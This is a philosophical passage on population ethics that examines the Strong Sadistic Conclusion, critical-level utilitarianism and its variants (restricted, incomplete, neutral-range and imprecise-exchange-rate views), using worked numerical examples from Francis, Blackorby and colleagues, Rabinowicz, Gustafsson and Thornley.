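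Let *B* be a group of people who suffer so badly that, according to Weak Non-Sadism, adding them is never better than adding people with positive welfare. Let *A* contain trillions of excellent lives for every life in *B*, and let each excellent life be many times as good as a life in *B* is bad. Someone who denies Mere Addition for this reason thinks that adding enough barely good lives to *A* makes the resulting population worse than some population *Z* of only barely good lives. But *A* together with *B* might well be no worse than *Z*, since almost everyone in it flourishes. If so, adding the barely good lives to *A* is not at least as good as adding *B*, and Weak Non-Sadism is false.

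This argument challenges the 2011 theorem, whose proof also sets the suffering of *E* beside as many excellent lives as it needs. It does not refute Weak Non-Sadism because, as Francis acknowledges, one could instead take the conflict as a reason to keep Mere Addition. But it shows that someone who has already given up Mere Addition has a principled reason to give up Weak Non-Sadism too.

Francis therefore replaces the condition with one that compares populations by themselves. The Non-Additive Weak Non-Sadism Condition requires some negative level and some number of people such that any population of at least that many people, all at that level or all at a worse one, is worse than every population of positive lives. The theorem shows that no population axiology satisfies this condition together with five others:

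- **Finite Fine-Grainedness:** a finite series of small steps connects any two welfare levels, one of which is higher than the other.
- **Acyclicity:** no series of populations, each worse than the next, leads back to where it began.
- **General Non-Elitism:** gains for enough worse-off people outweigh a small loss to one better-off person.
- **General Non-Extreme Priority:** large gains for enough people with barely good lives outweigh a small loss to one person, however badly off.
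- **Additive Anti-Repugnance:** whoever else exists, adding some number of excellent lives is better than adding enough terrible lives together with any number of barely good ones.

The proof constructs four populations. The welfare levels here are only illustrative, and each group has the size that the conditions require.

| Population | Members |
|---|---|
| 1 | An enormous group *Z* and two smaller groups, *B* and *B*′, all at 1 |
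| 2 | *Z* at 2, with *B* and *B*′ at −100 |
| 3 | A group *A* at 100, with *B* at −100 |
| 4 | *A* and *B*, all at −50 |

Repeated use of General Non-Elitism and General Non-Extreme Priority implies that small gains for enough people in *Z* outweigh the losses to *B* and *B*′, so population 2 is better than population 1. Population 3 is better than population 2 by Additive Anti-Repugnance, with *B* as the background. Population 4 is better than population 3 because *B* is large enough for its members' gains to outweigh the losses to *A*. But everyone in population 4 has negative welfare and everyone in population 1 has positive welfare, so the non-additive condition makes population 4 worse than population 1. These rankings form a cycle, which violates Acyclicity.

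Critical-level utilitarianism with a critical level of 10 agrees with the first three rankings but puts population 4 above population 1, a ranking of the kind the Strong Sadistic Conclusion describes. Francis holds that we should reject positive critical-level views because they fail the non-additive condition, but the theorem gives no separate reason to accept that condition. A critical-level theorist who accepts the Strong Sadistic Conclusion can keep the other five premises.

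The non-additive condition is also somewhat stronger than a denial of the Strong Sadistic Conclusion. A theory denies the conclusion if it holds that, for some population of negative lives, no population of positive lives is worse. The condition requires those negative lives to be worse than any population of positive lives. A theory that cannot compare the two populations, such as the repaired version of antifrustrationism, therefore fails the condition without implying the conclusion.

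Francis would reject Additive Anti-Repugnance instead, and accept a version of the Very Repugnant Conclusion. The case for the premise is that a drab future does not become better than an excellent one merely because some unaffected aliens exist in a distant part of the universe. But the proof needs a much more specific background. If we add up gains and losses, population 4 is better than population 3 only if *B* is more than three times the size of *A*. In that case, more than three quarters of the people in population 3 are in torment, while almost everyone in population 2 has a life worth living.

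Someone who denies Mere Addition because they care about how well off most people are, as Carlson does, could reasonably prefer population 2. Average utilitarianism also prefers it, and still avoids the Repugnant Conclusion when there is no background population. Francis grants that this combination is consistent, but objects that it lets enough barely good lives outweigh excellent ones, which is what people find repugnant in the original conclusion. But for someone who cares about proportions, the numbers matter here because they determine whether most people live in torment.

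## Can a critical-level theorist accept it or avoid it?

Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson accept the Strong Sadistic Conclusion as a drawback of critical-level utilitarianism. They define "the sadistic conclusion" in its strong form and consider it desirable to avoid. But they think existence independence matters more, and they give two reasons for not worrying much about failing to avoid it.

One reason is that the conclusion only spells out what the theory already implies about lives below the critical level. If the critical level is 10, a million people at 9 are a better population than a million people at −100, but each further person at 9 makes the first population worse. Anyone who already regards such additions as undesirable should not be surprised that enough of them would make the first population worse than the second.

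This explains why the conclusion follows, but gives no independent reason to believe it. Someone could agree that adding people at 9 is undesirable and still deny that the badness adds up to more than that of a million people's torment. Rank-discounted utilitarianism, for example, limits how much it can add up to. The defence needs a reason to think that small bads add up without limit, and Blackorby and colleagues come close to giving one in a footnote. They consider the "reverse repugnant conclusion", that any population in misery is better than some much larger population whose lives are only slightly worse than neutral, and they find it hard to see what is repugnant about it. But those slightly bad lives are bad for the people living them, whereas every life in the larger population of the Strong Sadistic Conclusion is good for the person living it, so the badness that adds up there isn't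 bad for anyone.

A case adapted from Arrhenius shows how odd this kind of badness is even when nobody has a bad life. With a critical level of 10, a childless couple, each at welfare 5, have a total value of −10. If they instead had four children, all six people would be at 8. They would be equally well off, and better off than the couple would have been without children. But the total value would be −12, so critical-level utilitarianism ranks the family as worse than the childless couple.

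Blackorby and colleagues' other reason is practical. If some available option has an average welfare above the critical level, the option that the theory ranks best will too, so it will never be a world of misery. They conclude that the sadistic conclusion need not concern us if the average welfare of everyone who ever lives is above the critical level. That is true when we compare whole populations, but existence independence means that the same sadistic ranking applies when we add people to an existing population. Suppose that ten billion people at 100 will exist whatever happens, and the only choice is between adding a million people at −100 and adding 110,000,001 people at 9. The average stays above 99 either way, but critical-level utilitarianism still ranks adding the million people in torment as better.

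### Is it only a choice between two bad things?

Stuart Armstrong defends the ordinary Sadistic Conclusion from the premise that creating a large underclass, with lives barely worth living, is a bad outcome. If it is, some other bad outcomes will be less bad, and one of them might be creating a single person whose life is slightly worse than neutral. The economist Sreenivasan Subramanian develops this defence in the Journal Ethics, Economics and Common Goods (2023). He argues that the Sadistic Conclusion ranks one bad thing above another without endorsing either. He adds that people who find the Repugnant Conclusion repugnant because it favours lives barely worth living have little reason to object when a theory declines to favour such lives.

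But the objection to the strong claim is that critical-level utilitarianism treats torment on any scale as a lesser evil than a large enough population of barely good lives. Replying that the theory still counts torment as an evil does not answer this. Disliking the Repugnant Conclusion does not commit anyone to the strong claim either, because one can deny that a vast number of barely good lives is better than a population of excellent lives without thinking that it is worse than a population in torment.

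Armstrong's example also depends on the victim's life being only just below neutral. Lives slightly above zero differ so little from lives slightly below it that it would be strange if no number of lives slightly above zero could be as bad as one slightly below. A life at 9 and a life at −100 are much further apart. Rank-discounted utilitarianism treats the two cases differently, so one can accept Armstrong's whole argument and still reject the Strong Sadistic Conclusion.

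Subramanian quotes a later formulation by Arrhenius that covers any number of "tormented lives", but his own most persuasive case has very few victims, whose negative welfare is arbitrarily small. He grants that the right ranking may depend on how miserable the victims are, how deprived the underclass is and how large each group is. He compares this to valuing both high average income and equality, since a reasonable person who values both will choose the richer distribution in some cases and the more equal one in others.

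His compromise is to set the critical level where the sum of two discomforts is smallest. He supposes that people feel one discomfort at endorsing lives that are less than decent, and another at failing to endorse lives that are better than barely worth living. If the thresholds for these discomforts are 10 and 4, and both grow at the same rate, the compromise is 7. But 7 is still a positive critical level, and it implies that 107,000,001 people at 6 are worse than a million people at −100. Both discomforts concern lives with positive welfare, so the suffering of the people at −100 doesn't affect the level.

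### Restricting the theory

For anyone who insists on avoiding both the Repugnant Conclusion and the Strong Sadistic Conclusion, Blackorby and colleagues offer restricted critical-level utilitarianism. It sorts populations into three bands by average welfare:

- If the average is above the critical level, it ranks them by critical-level utilitarianism.
- If the average is positive but no higher than the critical level, it ranks them by their average.
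- If the average is zero or negative, it ranks them by their total.

Every population in a higher band is better than every population in a lower one. A population of positive lives is therefore always better than a population of negative lives, and the Strong Sadistic Conclusion is false.

But the restricted theory violates existence independence. With a critical level of 2, whether it is better for the parent to help a disabled child or have a second child can depend on Euclid's welfare. If his welfare was 10, helping the existing child has a value of 15 and having another has a value of 14, so helping is better. If it was −14, the values are −4 and −3, so having another child is better. Blackorby and colleagues prefer the unrestricted theory. They also suspect that decision makers will have to act as if existence independence were true, because they know so little about the long dead.

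The restriction does not prevent the sadistic ranking when other people exist. If there are also ten billion people at 100, either of the additions described earlier leaves the average in the top band, where the restricted theory agrees with critical-level utilitarianism. It therefore also favours adding the million people at −100. The same is true for any group of sufferers if the happy background population is large enough. Like average utilitarianism, restricted critical-level utilitarianism avoids the strong claim but violates Weak Non-Sadism.

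### A range of critical levels

Incomplete Critical-Level Utilitarianism, another proposal by Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, keeps existence independence but gives up the assumption that any two populations are comparable. As Arrhenius states it in his thesis, it ranks populations of the same size by total welfare. If *A* and *B* differ in size, *A* is better only if critical-level utilitarianism ranks it better for every critical level from 0 to some positive upper limit. If different levels give different rankings, the populations are incommensurable.

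Suppose the range runs from 0 to 10. The two populations from the original derivation then have these values:

| Critical level | A million people at −100 | 110,000,001 people at 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −100,000,000 | 990,000,009 |
| 5 | −105,000,000 | 440,000,004 |
| 10 | −110,000,000 | −110,000,001 |

The people at 9 are better than the million at −100 if the critical level is 0 or 5, but not if it is 10, so the two populations are incommensurable. Since the range includes 0, no population of positive lives can be worse than a population of negative ones, and the theory avoids the Strong Sadistic Conclusion. To avoid it, the range has to include 0, or levels close enough to 0 that no positive life falls below all of them. If the range ran from 5 to 10, a population of 52,500,001 people at 3 would be worse than the million at −100 at every level in the range.

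Arrhenius finds this way out "even more counter-intuitive" than the theory's failure to rank excellent lives above barely good ones. For any number of hellish lives, there is some larger number of positive lives that the theory does not rank as better. In the example, adding the people in torment comes out better only at critical levels within a hundred-millionth of 10, but that is enough to block the ranking. The theory also violates Weak Non-Sadism, which requires that adding the positive lives be at least as good as adding the hellish ones.

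Wlodek Rabinowicz, who has defended a theory with the same structure, agrees that this is a serious problem. In *Getting Personal*, his contribution to the Institute for Futures Studies' *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations* (2020), he calls the failure to rank terrible lives as worse "worrying and highly implausible".

A defender could try to explain why the two populations are incommensurable, but Arrhenius considers several explanations and finds that none fits. Values other than welfare, such as liberty, might conflict with it, but the comparison assumes that other things are equal. It might be impossible to compare different people's welfare, but critical-level theories presuppose that it is possible. Some lives might be incommensurable with each other, but a life in hell is hardly incommensurable with a life worth living.

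Parfit once suggested that a difference in population size by itself makes comparisons imprecise. In *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, Arrhenius recalls urging him to look instead to conflicts between values, such as that between the quality of the best things in life and the quantity of welfare, and Parfit came to agree. This view might help with the Repugnant Conclusion, where the smaller population has higher quality and the larger one has more total welfare. But it does not support calling the people at −100 and the people at 9 incommensurable, because a population in torment has neither higher quality nor more welfare.

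The philosopher John Broome holds instead that there is one critical level, but that its place in the range is indeterminate. A claim is determinately true if it is true wherever the level might be. This makes the Strong Sadistic Conclusion harder to avoid. If every candidate level is positive and has positive welfare levels below it, the conclusion is true on each candidate, and so determinately true. This holds even if no particular population of positive lives is determinately worse than the million at −100. If 0 is also a candidate, the conclusion is indeterminate, but not false.

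Critical ranges also allow lives with nothing good or bad in them, which Thornley calls blank, to cancel out enormous differences in value. Thornley develops this objection from one of Broome's. With a range from 0 to 10, a million people at 100 are clearly better than a million people at −100. Add 20,000,001 blank lives to the happy population, and at a critical level of 10 its value falls to −110,000,010, just below that of the miserable one. The enlarged population is therefore no longer better than the miserable one. Lives with a little happiness and no suffering can have the same effect. Thornley argues that moving the range up or down does not help, because it will always include some lives with only good things in them or some with only bad things.

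### Moving the zero

A critical-level theorist might deny that a life at 9 is good for the person living it, but this helps little if the theory has a single critical level. If lives at 10 are neutral, subtracting 10 from each person's welfare only measures welfare from its true zero, and the theory is total utilitarianism. It implies that enough people just above 10 would be better than any population of excellent lives.

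Rabinowicz proposes a range of neutral lives instead. He counts a life as good for a person if it is better for her than not existing, and bad if it is worse. A life in the neutral range is incommensurable with not existing. Some lives in the range can still be better than others. A life at 7 is better than a life at 3, so they cannot both be as good as nonexistence, but they can both be incommensurable with it. Rabinowicz explains this incommensurability by saying that it may be permissible to prefer living such a life to not existing, and equally permissible to prefer not existing.

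Gustafsson makes a similar proposal in *Population axiology and the possibility of a fourth category of absolute value*, where he calls these lives "undistinguished" to separate them from exactly neutral lives. If the critical range and the neutral range are the same, every good life is above all the critical levels and every bad life is below them. Adding good lives is then always better than adding bad ones, whoever else exists, so these theories avoid both sadistic conclusions and satisfy Weak Non-Sadism.

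The million people at −100 are still incommensurable with the 110,000,001 at 9, though. The only change is in how we describe the lives at 9, which no longer count as good. In a correction to his article, Gustafsson writes that if we accept that certain short lives are undistinguished, it "shouldn't seem strange or repugnant" that enough of them are incomparable with many very bad lives. That is reasonable if the short lives really have little to recommend them. But Thornley's point about ranges applies here too. If any two lives are comparable in welfare, and welfare can vary by small enough steps, the neutral range will include some life that has happiness and nothing bad in it, or some life that has suffering and nothing good. It is hard to see why the happy life isn't good for the person who lives it, or why the life of suffering isn't bad.

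The Repugnant Conclusion also returns, because lives just above the neutral range are barely good and enough of them are better than any population of excellent lives. In 2009 Rabinowicz thought this was less repugnant than the original, since the whole neutral range separates barely good lives from bad ones. He now thinks a genuinely repugnant conclusion can return once some lives are incommensurable with each other, and not only with nonexistence. He would keep the idea of a neutral range even if the utilitarian theory built on it has to be abandoned.

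### Thornley's taxonomy

Thornley classifies these theories by comparing two sets of welfare levels. The critical set contains the levels at which adding a life makes a population neither better nor worse. The neutral set contains the levels at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Either set can be a single level or a range. Which sadistic conclusion follows depends on how they line up:

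| Position of the critical set | What follows |
|---|---|
| Above the neutral set, with a level between them | Any population of awful lives is better than some population of good lives |
| Above the neutral set, with no level between them | Any population of awful lives is better than some population of neutral lives |
| Overlapping the neutral set | None of these conclusions |
| Below the neutral set, with no level between them | Any population of wonderful lives is worse than some population of neutral lives |
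| Below the neutral set, with a level between them | Any population of wonderful lives is worse than some population of bad lives |

The top row is the Strong Sadistic Conclusion in Thornley's wording, and the bottom row is its mirror image. A theorist who lowers the critical level to avoid the first conclusion will therefore face the second if they lower it too far.

Total utilitarianism belongs in the middle row, but Thornley argues that it shares a different problem with every theory that has a single critical level. Two lives might differ only in that one has slightly more pleasure and slightly less pain, such as one more sweet and one fewer hangnail. If the critical level falls between them, any population of wonderful lives is worse than some large enough population of the better lives, and any population of awful lives is better than some large enough population of the worse ones.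 He calls this Maximal Repugnance. Raising the critical level from 0 to 10 makes it easier to accept that lives just above the level can outweigh wonderful ones, but harder to accept that lives just below it can be collectively worse than awful ones. The Strong Sadistic Conclusion is thus one part of a problem that no choice of a single critical level removes.

### Imprecise exchange rates

Thornley's own theory, the Imprecise Exchange Rates View, drops the assumption that a single number measures how good a life is. In its simplest version, a life has an amount of happiness *h* and an amount of suffering *s*, and its value is

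*rh* − (1 − *r*)*s*

where *r* is the weight given to happiness. There is no uniquely correct weight, only a range of admissible ones, say from 0.4 to 0.6. One population is at least as good as another if its total value is at least as great for every admissible weight. A life with 8 units of happiness and 7 of suffering has a value of −1 at a weight of 0.4 and 2 at a weight of 0.6, so it is neither good nor bad. A blank life has a value of 0 at every weight, so adding any number of blank lives changes nothing.

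A good life never has a negative value at any admissible weight, and a bad life never has a positive one. Any population of good lives is therefore better than any population of bad lives, and adding any good lives to a background population is better than adding any bad lives. The view avoids every form of sadism in Thornley's taxonomy. It also satisfies existence independence, because it adds up values separately for each weight.

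But a life with a tiny amount of happiness and no suffering is good at every weight, so enough such lives are better than any population of wonderful ones. Thornley replies that we should imagine these lives as a dreamless sleep with one small pleasure. A life of potatoes and Muzak is the wrong picture, he argues, because it would bore anyone with an ordinary human psychology, and boredom is a kind of suffering. He finds the conclusion less repugnant when he imagines the lives this way. Others may find it more repugnant, since a world of people who are almost always unconscious would be better than a flourishing civilisation. Someone who adopted a positive critical level to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion would lose most of the benefit they adopted it for.

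The view also implies that some good lives are not better than some neutral ones. A life with 1 unit of happiness and no suffering is good, but it is incommensurable with a neutral life with 8 units of happiness and 7 of suffering. Thornley accepts this because it seems reasonable to be unsure whether a quiet, slightly pleasant life is better than a turbulent one.

A large enough population of turbulent lives can still be incommensurable with hell. Consider a million people who each have 100 units of suffering and no happiness, and 60,000,001 people who each have 8 units of happiness and 7 of suffering. With a weight of 0.4 on happiness, the larger population has the lower value by one unit. With a weight of 0.6, its value is much higher, so the two are incommensurable. This is easier to accept than the same result for people at 9 on a critical-range theory, because the larger population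 contains more than four times as much suffering as the smaller.
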